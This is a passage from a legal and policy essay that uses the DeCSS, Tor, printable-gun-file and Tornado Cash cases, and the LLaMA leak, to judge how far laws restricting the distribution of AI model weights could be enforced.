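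Corley also argued that an order would be futile because the program was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but he rejected the argument for two reasons. First, if wide copying were a defence, anyone facing an order would get others to copy the file beforehand. Second, an order applies to particular defendants, and someone who threatens to burn a pasture cannot excuse it by pointing to a wildfire already approaching. Corley's popular site could still supply DeCSS every day to people who did not yet have it. The same reasoning would apply to a distributor of AI weights who relied on the existence of mirrors.

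In August 2000, Kaplan permanently barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. He thought the ban on links would matter most for foreign sites, which the studios might be unable to sue. To protect ordinary linking, he required clear and convincing evidence that whoever posted the link knew the program was on the linked site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and kept the link to spread the program. Corley's appeals to readers made all three easy to prove.

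The Second Circuit upheld the order in November 2001. Judge Jon Newman agreed with Corley that computer code can be speech. The encryption rulings had dealt with source code, but Newman also included object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. He reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that experienced programmers can read object code. He added that instructions are still speech even if they need a machine, just as a recipe is still speech although it needs an oven.

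However, Newman held that code is also a working device. A recipe produces nothing until a cook reads, understands and follows it, whereas a program can produce its result at the click of a mouse. Congress had banned DeCSS because it could unlock discs, regardless of what it might teach a programmer. Newman compared this to a ban on skeleton keys that happened to have slogans written on them. He therefore applied a version of the lenient draft-card test that Richey had used against Karn. That test does not require a law to be the least restrictive one available, and the ban on DeCSS passed.

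Newman acknowledged that, as far as he could see, a court had to allow either some loss of communication or some unlawful decryption. He left that choice to Congress.

Winning the argument that code is speech may therefore help distributors of weights less than its supporters hope. Even if a court treated weights as speech, it would probably apply only this lenient test to a rule that regulated a model because of what it can do. Corley did not take the case to the Supreme Court, so the ruling binds the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

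### Different results in California and Norway

DVD CCA had sued first, in California, on 27 December 1999, under trade secret law. It named every site operator it could identify, including Andrew Bunner, a programmer and part-time Linux user who thought DeCSS would make Linux more attractive. A judge ordered the defendants to stop publishing the program but refused to ban links to it because he thought a ban would be "overbroad and extremely burdensome". Only Bunner appealed, though he had apparently removed the file soon after the suit began.

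The Court of Appeal decided that the order violated Bunner's freedom of speech. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California disagreed, but only on the assumption that DVD CCA had a good trade secret claim. Stanford CIS (2003), a summary from Stanford's internet law centre, notes that the court called its holding "quite limited". The judges sent the case back for the lower court to check the assumption.

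DVD CCA tried to drop the case, but the Court of Appeal ruled anyway in February 2004 because the issue might come up again. Hundreds of sites had posted DeCSS before DVD CCA sued, and there was no evidence that the information was still secret when Bunner posted it. An order against disclosure therefore could not protect it as a trade secret.

The California judges and Kaplan shared a worry, and both opinions quote a 1995 ruling by a judge who was troubled that any internet user could destroy valuable intellectual property by posting it. They reached opposite results because a trade secret loses its protection when everybody knows it, while the DMCA bans a tool however many people already have it. Wide copying can therefore be a good legal defence, but only where the law protects secrecy or, as with the published exclusion in American export rules, stops applying to material once it is published.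 Bunner's victory was also narrow, since the judges ruled on a limited record, called such postings unethical, and thought the postings probably broke other laws.

The studios' association and DVD CCA reported Johansen to Økokrim, Norway's economic crime police, in January 2000. Prosecutors charged him two years later under a section of the criminal code against opening other people's letters or breaking into their data. They asked for a 90-day suspended sentence and the confiscation of his computer. The Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003 because he had bought his films lawfully and the program had a lawful use.

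The prosecutors appealed, and after a second full trial an appeals court acquitted Johansen again that December. *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case* (Rieber-Mohn, 2004) explains the reasoning. Norwegian copyright law let people copy works for private use, and buyers had good reason to back up their DVDs because the discs are easy to damage. A notice on the cover forbidding copies could not take that right away. The nomad's reverse engineering was also lawful because its purpose was to make products work together. The judges accepted that other people might use DeCSS unlawfully, but they did not find Johansen guilty of attempting to help them, since the program also had a lawful use.

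The studios complained that the ruling would encourage piracy, according to a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times, *Oslo Court OKs Personal Copying of DVDs*. Økokrim confirmed on 5 January 2004 that it would not appeal again, according to EDRi's *Norway* (2004). In New York, Kaplan had dismissed the Linux argument as irrelevant because the DMCA's ban depended on what the tool was designed to do, not why somebody wanted it. Norway had no such law at the time, according to CDRinfo's *Norwegian Court again acquits 'DVD Jon'*. Norway banned circumvention tools in 2005, so the acquittals would not protect somebody who released a similar program there today.

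Living abroad did not protect every developer from the DMCA. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* mentions Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who faced criminal charges under the anti-trafficking provision. American agents arrested him in 2001, while he was visiting Las Vegas for a conference, over software that unlocked electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and a jury acquitted his employer.

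### T-shirts, haiku and a prime number

The lawsuits prompted many people who had no particular need for DeCSS to copy it. On 28 December 1999, the day after DVD CCA sued, protesters stood outside the California courthouse handing out diskettes and printed code. Others sold T-shirts with part of the program on the back, and some ran contests for the best way to spread it.

Kaplan's first order covered code but not an English description of the same method. In response, David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected versions that fell somewhere in between. His online gallery included the method in plain English, in obscure programming languages and as a long series of haiku. Its stated aim, as quoted by LinuxSecurity, was to expose "the absurdity of Judge Kaplan's position" that the law can treat source code differently from other writing. Programmers at MIT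 wrote a version in fewer than 500 characters. In 2001 the mathematician Phil Carmody found a prime number more than a thousand digits long that, written in binary, was a compressed copy of the source code.

According to *Movie Industry Frowns on Professor's Software Gallery* (Gallagher, 2001), the film industry called Touretzky a pirate, though it never sued him. One student whose translation appeared in the gallery asked to remain anonymous in case mathematical formulas were no longer protected speech.

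The gallery did show that no clear line separates a program from a description of it. Touretzky testified at Corley's trial, and Kaplan found that he had "convincingly demonstrated" that code and English can convey the same ideas. But Touretzky admitted under questioning that this could mean either that the order was too broad, because it banned code, or that it was too narrow, because it allowed the descriptions. USENIX's *Other DeCSS Issues*, a slide from a 2002 talk by the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, addresses the second possibility. It lists the gallery, the T-shirts and even a law professor's links to DeCSS, and concludes that all of them would violate the DMCA under the reasoning in Corley.

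The protest copies were also weak evidence that the public could still get a working tool. Someone had to type in the code from a T-shirt before it would run, and the shortest programs only did the descrambling, so users had to find the disc's key themselves. The protest also depended on the program being tiny, and AI weights are much larger.

### libdvdcss and the lawful market

DeCSS soon became obsolete. Its main successor is libdvdcss, a free software library from VideoLAN, the French non-profit project behind the VLC media player. The library lets a media player read scrambled discs. It can work out the keys from the disc instead of depending on one manufacturer's key, so DVD CCA cannot disable it by withdrawing a licence.

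*LibDVDCSS* (2014), a Linux project's discussion and vote on whether to include the library, gives the legal case for it. The case relies on a 2008 decision by France's highest administrative court about making products work together, and on VideoLAN being based outside the United States and so "outside US jurisdiction". VideoLAN is in a similar position to the encryption projects that kept their code abroad. Nobody is known to have sued over libdvdcss, and VideoLAN still offered it for download in 2026.

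The big Linux distributions have been more cautious. Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and openSUSE leave libdvdcss out of their standard repositories for fear of laws like the DMCA. Debian and Ubuntu offer a small helper package that lets users download and install the library with two commands. Other distributions, such as Arch Linux, include the library itself. For Linux users, the law has meant spending a few minutes finding and following instructions.

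Companies that sold DVD copiers to the American public did much worse. 321 Studios, which made a popular copying program, lost to the film studios in federal court in 2004 and closed that year. RealNetworks took more care with RealDVD, which it released in September 2008. The company had a CSS licence, and the program kept copied films encrypted and limited how many computers could play them. The film studios sued at once, and a judge in San Francisco halted sales within days. In August 2009 she issued a longer-lasting order, reasoning that selling a tool to copy DVDs was illegal even if a DVD's owner might be entitled to make a backup. RealNetworks gave up in 2010 and paid the film studios $4.5 million towards their legal costs.

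RealDVD had far more protection against piracy than libdvdcss, which leaves the user with an ordinary unscrambled film. The studios could stop RealDVD because RealNetworks had American offices, customers and a licence it could lose. The DMCA kept simple DVD copiers out of American shops, and mainstream manufacturers kept building players on the industry's terms, but anyone who looked for libdvdcss could still download it for free. A model-level rule could similarly bind the companies that sell AI products while leaving unmarked or untested models online.

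### The LLaMA leak

The closest AI parallel to these takedown efforts began with the leak of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. In early March somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Copies spread through BitTorrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another without a central host.

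Meta responded with takedown notices under a different part of the DMCA, which lets copyright owners ask a host to remove infringing material. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, took down a project that helped people download the weights. But the people exchanging the files over BitTorrent had no host that Meta could notify. Within weeks programmers had adapted the smaller LLaMA models to run on laptops. That July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

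The leak was not a conscientious refusal. No law had ordered anyone to withhold the weights, the leaker gave no public account of their reasons, and the developer itself was trying to get the files back. Meta's legal claim was also less certain than the studios' because it was unclear whether copyright protects weights. Training produces weights automatically, and American copyright law requires a human author.

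## Tor: a project that refuses to build in access for governments

Tor is a free program for using the internet anonymously. The Tor Project, the American nonprofit that develops it, has promised never to build in access for governments. A distributor of AI weights who refused a model-level rule would be taking a similar stand, since both concern what goes into the software. But no government has publicly ordered the Tor Project to change its program. Officials have searched and prosecuted volunteers who carry Tor's traffic, and Russia has blocked the network. Tor lost many of its Russian users because of the block, but a similar block would have much less effect on people who had already downloaded an AI model.

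### Who runs Tor

A website normally receives each visitor's network address, which police can often trace to a household through the internet provider. OONI's *Russia started blocking Tor* explains that Tor hides this address by passing the traffic through relays, which are computers run by volunteers. A connection usually goes through three relays. The user's program encrypts the request in three layers, and each relay removes one. Only the first relay receives the user's address, and only the last, called the exit relay, can read the destination. The website receives the exit relay's address instead of the user's, so a complaint about illegal traffic leads police to the person who runs that relay.

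The user's program also needs a list of working relays. A handful of servers called directory authorities, run by people the developers trust, agree on this list and publish it. Their operators can also remove relays, and in October 2019 they were preparing to drop those running old versions of Tor that the developers no longer supported.

The Tor Project therefore writes the software but keeps no record of who visits which site. In its social contract, a published statement of principles, the project says it designs and runs its tools "without collecting identifiable information about our users". A court could order the project to hand over its records, but they would not identify the people behind Tor traffic. An exit operator could not usually identify them either.

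Investigators can still sometimes identify Tor users by watching parts of the network or by exploiting the users' mistakes. Germany's federal criminal police tracked down an operator of Boystown, a site for sharing child abuse images that was reachable through Tor, according to the German broadcaster DW. To make every user traceable, a government would have to force the developers to change the program.

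### A promise that no order has tested

The developers published their promise in August 2016: "We will never implement front doors or back doors into our projects." A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get past a program's protections. The Tor Project also commits to publishing its source code and, where feasible, letting outsiders verify the finished programs, so anyone who orders a secret back door risks having a stranger find it.

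The United States could easily serve an order on the Tor Project, which is based there, and also has some financial leverage over it. Tor grew out of research funded by the US Navy, according to Global Voices' *Russia blocks access to Tor browser website* (2021), and in some years American agencies have supplied most of the organisation's income. The National Science Foundation helped pay for its public usage statistics. Boing Boing's *The Tor Project's social contract* (2016), which reported the promise, also mentioned the leverage the American government could apply.

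In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps, and regulators later extended it to broadband providers. The Act does not require the Tor Project to add a wiretap, because the project distributes software and does not provide its users' connections.

The government also has reasons to leave Tor alone. Interfax's *Tor anonymizer once again banned by court in Russia* (2022) lists intelligence services among Tor's users, along with companies and journalists. An anonymity network works only if it has many kinds of users, because otherwise anyone seen using it would stand out. A back door would expose American officials and the foreign dissidents Washington wants to help, as well as criminals.

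Russia has come closest to making Tor change its software. A law in force since November 2017 forbids anonymising services from giving access to websites on the state's blocklist. If officials applied this law to Tor, the developers could comply only by adding a filter. Russia can block such tools through an administrative procedure, but Tor's lawyer, Abashina, told ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, that nobody had started this procedure against Tor.

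On the public record, the Tor Project has not defied a law about the contents of its software. Governments can issue orders in secret, so the lack of a public one does not prove that nobody has tried. Rawls's conscientious refuser disobeys a direct order, whereas the Tor Project has only said what it would do if it received one. Its record is evidence of how states work around a developer, but does not show that a developer can successfully resist a direct order. Prosecutors have charged the developers of other privacy software.

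### Cases against people who ran relays

William Weber, a 22-year-old IT administrator in Graz, Austria, ran exit relays. Police raided Weber's home over child abuse images that had passed through one of the relays. According to The Local, a news site, police took 20 computers, game consoles, tablets and phones. Prosecutors charged Weber in November 2013 with contributing to another person's crime. The following summer the regional court convicted Weber and imposed a three-month suspended sentence with three years' probation. The case cost Weber €30,000 in court and legal fees.

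Reports differ on what the court found criminal. The Local reported that Weber's knowing people could use the relay for crime was enough. That standard would threaten every exit operator, since they all know this. But the prosecution also had chat logs in which Weber recommended Tor for hosting child abuse images and offered servers for the purpose. Weber admitted the messages were real but said prosecutors had taken them out of context.

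The legal commentary *Austrian Court Sentenced a Tor Exit Node Operator* (2014) argues that running a relay would not have been enough to convict Weber without those messages. European law generally protects businesses that merely pass on other people's data, but not those that deliberately collaborate with a user in a crime. The head of Austria's association of internet providers told The Local that the ruling depended heavily on Weber's statements and was not a general ruling against Tor. This seems the better reading. Legal fees kept Weber from appealing, so no higher court settled the question.

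The same commentary warned that the court's reasoning could be more dangerous in countries that punish political speech. Three years later Russian police arrested Dmitry Bogatov, a mathematician who ran an exit relay at home. Somebody using his network address had posted on a system administrators' forum, urging people to bring Molotov cocktails to a protest. Bogatov explained that any Tor user could have written the posts, but police charged him in April 2017 with inciting terrorism and mass riots.

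Bogatov spent about three months in pretrial detention and then moved to house arrest in July, according to Meduza's *Freedom for a Tor-loving Russian mathematician* (2018). The only evidence against him was his relay's address. In May 2018 investigators dropped the case after concluding that he had committed no crime, his lawyer told the state news agency TASS (The Moscow Times, 2018). Meduza's *Russia finds a new Tor criminal* (2018) reports that a court ordered the arrest of another man on the same charges five days later. Bogatov became a witness in that case.

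German police have searched the homes of Tor supporters without charging them with a crime. In June 2018 they took between 50 and 70 devices from six people connected with Zwiebelfreunde, an association that ran relays and handled donations for privacy projects. Police were looking for the people who wrote a left-wing blog and used the email provider Riseup. The Daily Swig's *Was the search at Zwiebelfreunde a misunderstanding of Tor* reports that Zwiebelfreunde managed donations to Riseup but had never heard of the blog. The investigators considered its board members witnesses, not suspects, according to the Chaos Computer Club's *Hausdurchsuchungen bei Vereinsvorständen der Zwiebelfreunde und im OpenLab Augsburg*. A Munich court later ruled the search unlawful, and police returned the equipment.

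Another German association, Artikel 5, did run the exit relay that interested the police. Officers searched the home and office of Gero Kühn, a board member, in 2017 and again on 16 August 2024. The second search lasted an hour and a half. Officers took billing paperwork for the relay but no hardware, though Kühn wrote that they had threatened to take the equipment that Kühn's software business depended on. In *Another police raid in Germany* (2024), a message to other relay operators, Kühn refused to let the association keep using Kühn's address while it ran exits. Artikel 5 called a meeting to find new board members or consider stopping its exit relays, or even closing down.

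Police action against exit operators is "rare", according to Kate Krauss, a Tor Project spokesperson. She said this after Seattle police searched the home of a couple they already knew ran an exit relay, the security company Sophos reported. None of these cases made it a crime simply to run a relay. But the developers' promise does not protect volunteers from searches. Volunteers gain nothing personally from running a relay, so a single search may make them stop, even if they would win in court.

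### Russia blocks the website and the network

Russian internet providers began blocking parts of the Tor network on 1 December 2021. On 7 December the regulator, Roskomnadzor, told the Tor Project to remove prohibited information from its website or lose access to Russian readers, and it blocked the site the same day. Roskomnadzor said the site carried information that helped people reach illegal content. Its demand covered only the website, not the Tor program.

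The regulator cited a December 2017 decision by a district court in Saratov as its legal basis. According to Global Voices, the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda pointed out that the court had not ordered anybody to block the site. It was also unclear why officials had waited four years to act. The Tor Project had not taken part in the original case and appealed on that ground in January 2022.

On appeal, the Saratov regional court overturned the decision on 19 May and sent the case back for a new hearing. Roskomnadzor kept the website on its blocklist until 22 July, according to TASS's *Media watchdog unblocks Tor Project in Russia*. Six days later the district court again declared the information prohibited, this time after a hearing with Tor's lawyers. Abashina complained that nobody had examined the program.

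ForkLog reported that the case also involved Google, which faced a demand to remove the Tor Browser from its app store. Google asked the court to postpone the hearing. An app store is a convenient target for a government because its operator has a business to protect and can remove a program without the developer's consent.

Even the May victory did little for Russian users. Vice's *Russia Reverses Decision on Blocking Tor Project's Website* noted at the time that the decision would not necessarily make the network easier to use. Providers could keep blocking connections to the relays whatever the court decided about the website. The timeline in Tor Project's *Tor Metrics* still lists the network blocking as running from December 2021 "to present".

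### How many Russians still use it

Just before the full block, Tor had more than 300,000 daily users in Russia, about 15% of its users worldwide. Only one country had more, according to *Responding to Tor censorship in Russia* (ggus, 2021), a post on the Tor Project's blog. The Tor Project's 2026 figures count people who connect directly to a public relay separately from those who connect through a bridge, a relay that is not publicly listed.

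| | Daily users in Russia | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | More than 300,000 | 15% of all users |
| 2026, direct connections | Fewer than 147,017 | Below 2.22% of direct users |
| 2026, through bridges | 95,651 | 49.49% of bridge users |

The figure for direct users is only an upper limit, because Russia is no longer among the ten countries with the most direct users. Tor Project's *Tor Metrics* lists Spain tenth, with 147,017. Russia's total in 2026 was therefore between about 96,000 and 243,000, a fall of between a fifth and two-thirds from 300,000. Over the same period Tor's estimated worldwide use more than tripled, so Russia's share of all users fell from 15% to less than 4%.

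These figures are rough. The Tor Project estimates the average number of users connected at one time and cannot tell how many different people use Tor. The 2021 figure may also overstate ordinary use, because the Russian count had jumped by about 100,000 in April 2019 for reasons the Tor Project lists as unknown. Some former users may have switched to other tools. Even so, blocking seems to have discouraged many people without stopping the most determined. Almost half of the world's Tor bridge users are now in Russia.

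The Tor Project and the Russian censors have been responding to each other ever since. By the first week of the block, volunteers had set up more than 400 new bridges. In December 2024 the developers began distributing a new type of bridge, which worked well in Russia for months. *Staying ahead of censors in 2025* (meskio and shelikhoo, 2025) reports that the censors started listing most of these bridges in June 2025. In Nordberg and Fifield's *2026 March update*, Fifield reported new blocking of another Tor connection tool in Russia.

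In April 2026, Russia also blocked Telegram, a messaging service through which Tor users get help. The Tor Project received 414 requests for help from Russian speakers over Telegram that month, 311 fewer than in February.

Russia keeps spending more on blocking. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) described intensifying blocks on virtual private networks (VPNs), which are also used to get past censorship, and the removal of VPN apps from app stores. The draft federal budget for 2027 sets aside 19.87 billion roubles for the national blocking system, about twice as much as before, according to The Moscow Times' *Власти удвоят расходы бюджета на блокировки интернета и борьбу с VPN* (2026). Blocking Tor is only a small part of what that money covers. But a government willing to spend this much can make a program much less useful even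 if its developer never obeys.

### Why the same block would not stop a downloaded model

Someone in Moscow who installed Tor in November 2021 still had the program in December, but it was of little use if their internet provider blocked the connection, because Tor works only while it can reach a relay. Tor also needs constant maintenance. Relay operators must install new versions, and the developers must respond whenever censors learn to recognise a connection. In July 2022 the developers released a version of the browser designed to cope with the Russian blocks.

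A downloaded AI model needs none of this. If Russia blocked Hugging Face, people there who already had the weights could keep using them offline. A search like the one at Kühn's home might persuade a volunteer to take down a mirror of the weights, but that would affect only people who didn't already have them. A block would have more effect on people who use a model through an online service or rent a remote computer to run one that is too large for their own. It would also keep people from getting new versions, which matters because models become outdated quickly.

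Tor's reliance on updates would also make an order against its developers more powerful than one against a distributor of weights. If a court forced the Tor Project to add a back door, most users would receive it in a routine update. Other programmers could publish a version without the back door, but they would have to persuade users to switch, and the directory authorities could refuse to list relays that ran their version. A distributor of weights who obeyed a similar order could change only the next release, and people could keep using the old one.

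## Printable gun files and cryptocurrency mixers: refusers whom governments pursued

Developers of printable gun files and cryptocurrency mixers have had more trouble than the developers of PGP, libdvdcss and Tor, none of whom went to prison for writing that software. Looking only at those three cases can give the impression that developers who openly refuse usually win. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes designs for guns people can make on a 3D printer, took its files down twice after official demands and has spent more than a decade in court. Courts in the Netherlands and New York have convicted four people who developed cryptocurrency mixers, which hide who paid whom. Yet people can still get the gun files and most of the mixing software.

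### The Liberator and the State Department

Cody Wilson, then a law student in Texas, started Defense Distributed in 2012 to show that governments could not control guns once anyone could download and print one. The printer maker Stratasys took back the printer it had leased him before he printed a gun. In May 2013, Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. By its own count, people downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days.

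The State Department then told Wilson to remove the files while it decided whether they were on the Munitions List, which had once covered encryption. As in the 1990s, officials treated posting a file online as exporting it. Wilson complied, but copies were already on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. The department took almost two years to decide, and by then Defense Distributed had sued.

In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, voted two to one against letting the company publish while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were protected speech. It reasoned that the files would stay online permanently if the company published and then lost, but that the company could still publish later if it waited and won. It gave little importance to the copies that had already been online for three years. The same reasoning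 would favour the government whenever a court had to decide quickly whether someone could release AI weights.

Despite its advantage, the government settled the case in June 2018, agreeing to let Defense Distributed publish and paying about $40,000 towards the company's legal costs. The files went up on 27 July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement's change to the export rules the next day. New Jersey's attorney general had separately threatened to sue the company if it kept supplying residents of the state. The files were off the website again by 31 July.

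Wilson had announced a political aim, but Defense Distributed mostly obeyed orders and then looked for a lawful alternative. From August to November 2018 it mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In 2019 the Seattle judge struck down the settlement's rule change, largely because the government had not explained why it had reversed its view of how dangerous the files were.

### How the gun-file rule works

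In January 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export controls, which are less strict for manufacturers. Those controls don't cover published information, which would have let anyone put the gun files online. The department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, therefore wrote an exception that kept some of the files under control.

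The exclusion and its exceptions are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*. Paragraph (a) defines published material as anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and it expressly includes material on public websites. Paragraph (b) keeps some published encryption software under control. Paragraph (c), the gun-file rule, applies to a file that meets all of these conditions:

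- it is for producing a firearm of a listed type, or its frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism;
- someone makes it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format;
- it is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that uses it to make the firearm, frame or receiver.

A printed book of gun designs, an online essay about the Liberator, or a file for an ammunition magazine would not meet these conditions. The drafters singled out one kind of file by what a machine could do with it, so they did not have to decide whether code is speech or whether the design was secret.

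Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021), a design file that is not quite ready to print is still covered if software can convert it with little or no further work by the user. Anyone who wants to post a covered file needs a licence first, and the bureau's policy is to refuse applications. Splitting a file into parts and supplying them separately may count as evasion. Criminal penalties reach 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation.

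The rule applies to a gun file no matter how many people have already downloaded it, and even if the bureau licensed one person to post it, everyone who reposted it would need a separate licence. The argument that won Bunner's DeCSS case in California would therefore not help someone who mirrors a gun file.

The rule also presumes that a posting is an export to the whole world. A publisher can avoid this by knowing that every downloader is in the United States or Canada and is not a foreign national from elsewhere. Having visitors tick a box to confirm this isn't enough. The bureau says domestic law governs the making of printed guns within the United States.

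A similar exception for AI weights would be easy to draft. It could cover models above some level of capability that are posted online in a format ordinary software can load. It would then apply separately to the developer, the host and every mirror. American officials could enforce it most easily against Hugging Face and other companies with American offices. The licence requirement would also be open to the objection that it gives officials too much discretion, which succeeded in Bernstein before the court withdrew its opinion.

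The gun-file rule took more than a year to come into full effect. In March 2020 another judge in Seattle stopped the State Department from giving up control of the files, so they stayed under its stricter rules. The Ninth Circuit overturned that order, and the Commerce Department took over on 26 May 2021.

### New Jersey's law and the Third Circuit

In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute to anyone in the state, except licensed gun manufacturers, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, a magazine or another component. The law covers more files than the federal export rule and applies however they are delivered, including on a USB drive mailed into the state.

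Defense Distributed challenged it as a restriction on speech and lost in February 2026. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey. She accepted that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but held that it does not cover "purely functional code" and that anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates something.

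Krause said a court should examine whether the code is source code or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. The Sixth Circuit had compared source code to a musical score in Junger's encryption case. Krause found the comparison misleading because every use of a score is expressive, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank is not speech even though it may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery.

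The court did not decide whether gun files are speech, because the company had listed its file types without explaining what each one did, which of them the law banned, or what ideas they conveyed. The company had declined the trial judge's invitation to add these details. A challenger with a fuller complaint might do better. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for code, if they can show that it is expressive.

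A distributor of AI weights would find Krause's test hard to meet, and would probably have to rely on the researchers who exchange weights. The appeals court in Corley treated DeCSS as speech and then upheld the ban on it. Under Krause's test, a distributor's case might fail before the court considered whether the restriction was justified.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech. The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) lists the petition on 10 August. New Jersey initially chose not to respond, but the Court asked for a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court had not acted on the petition by early December.

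In 2013 anyone in the world could download the Liberator from the company's site. The company has been publishing its files online again since 2020, under conditions that suit both governments. According to Krause's opinion, it screens visitors and excludes everyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

Excluded users can get gun files from other publishers. In 2020 a loose online group called Deterrence Dispensed released files for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine designed for people in countries with strict gun laws, who cannot easily buy factory-made parts. Insurgents in Myanmar have made it. The group's members mostly used pseudonyms and had no company that a state could sue. The restrictions have therefore changed the behaviour of the best-known American publisher without keeping printable gun files off the internet.

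### Tornado Cash

Payments on Ethereum, a public blockchain, are visible to everyone, so anybody who learns which address belongs to a person can follow that person's money. Tornado Cash, which Alexey Pertsev, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov launched in 2019, broke the trail:

1. The user deposited a fixed sum, such as 1 or 10 ether, into a shared pool, together with a code computed from a secret number.
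2. Later the user asked to withdraw the same sum to a new address. They attached a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that they knew the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one.
3. A second code computed from the secret stopped them from withdrawing the same deposit twice.

Smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, held the money and checked the proofs. After the developers gave up their control over the pool contracts in May 2020, nobody could change them, switch them off or refuse a customer. The founders still maintained the website that most people used to access the contracts, and they held TORN, a related token they could sell.

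On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to deal with the mixer. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion was close to the total that had ever passed through the mixer. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had identified about $1.5 billion of it as criminal.

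Within hours, GitHub removed the source code and suspended the developers' accounts, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC froze coins at the listed addresses, and firms that connect wallets to Ethereum blocked requests. Some of these measures went further than the law required. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted the code for teaching and research. In September the Treasury confirmed that Americans could lawfully copy, publish and discuss the code, and GitHub then restored it.

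Tornado Cash's contracts kept running. In November 2022, nearly 80% of new Ethereum blocks came through services that left out transactions involving sanctioned addresses. This slowed Tornado Cash withdrawals but could not stop them, because they could still go through in the remaining blocks.

Chainalysis, another tracing firm, found that the money flowing into the mixer fell by 68% in the 30 days after the sanctions. Deposits then recovered, reaching nearly $2 billion in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023, even though the sanctions were still in force. These totals also vary with the price of ether, so they are a poor guide to the number of users. North Korean hackers were among those who returned, after police seized Sinbad, the mixer they had been using instead. The sanctions probably deterred law-abiding people most, since they had more to fear from breaking them.

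### Van Loon and the end of the sanctions

Six users of Tornado Cash, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, sued the Treasury. Sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, in an opinion by Judge Willett, that an unchangeable smart contract is not property. Property is something a person can own, and nobody could own these contracts because nobody could control them or keep others from using them. The Treasury's own definition of property also covered only things that people can own, as Notice & Comment explains. Levin, McDonald and colleagues conclude in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers.

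The ruling helps only projects whose developers have given up control, which probably excludes the many blockchain projects that keep some control over their services, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* adds that the judges left open whether the Treasury could have sanctioned Tornado Cash as an organisation.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. In its announcement, quoted in WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025), the Treasury described this as a discretionary decision made in view of "novel legal and policy issues". It then argued that the case was moot, as the government had in the encryption cases. This time the judge ruled anyway,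 and in April he declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. The Treasury had left Semenov on the list, as the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* points out.

Released weights resemble the contracts in Van Loon in one respect, since the developer cannot alter or recall the copies. But a model's developer usually keeps a licence, a brand and perhaps copyright, all of which somebody can own. Van Loon also doesn't limit laws that apply regardless of property, such as an export control or a duty to publish documents.

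### Pertsev and Storm

Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after the sanctions began. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The defence argued that the contracts ran automatically and that he could not have stopped criminals from using them. The judges answered that he and his co-founders had designed the mixer to work as it did and had chosen to build it without effective safeguards. In February 2025 a court released him with an electronic tag to prepare his appeal.

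The Fifth Circuit and the Dutch court drew opposite conclusions from the developers' loss of control over the contracts. The Fifth Circuit ruled that it took the contracts outside the sanctions law, while the Dutch court treated it as a choice that made the developers responsible for what followed. Both can be right, because they were applying different laws, one about property and the other about personal guilt. But a developer who gives up control to protect the software may still be held responsible for how it is used. A distributor who releases weights knowing that nobody can recall them could face the Dutch court's argument in any country that punishes people for helping criminals.

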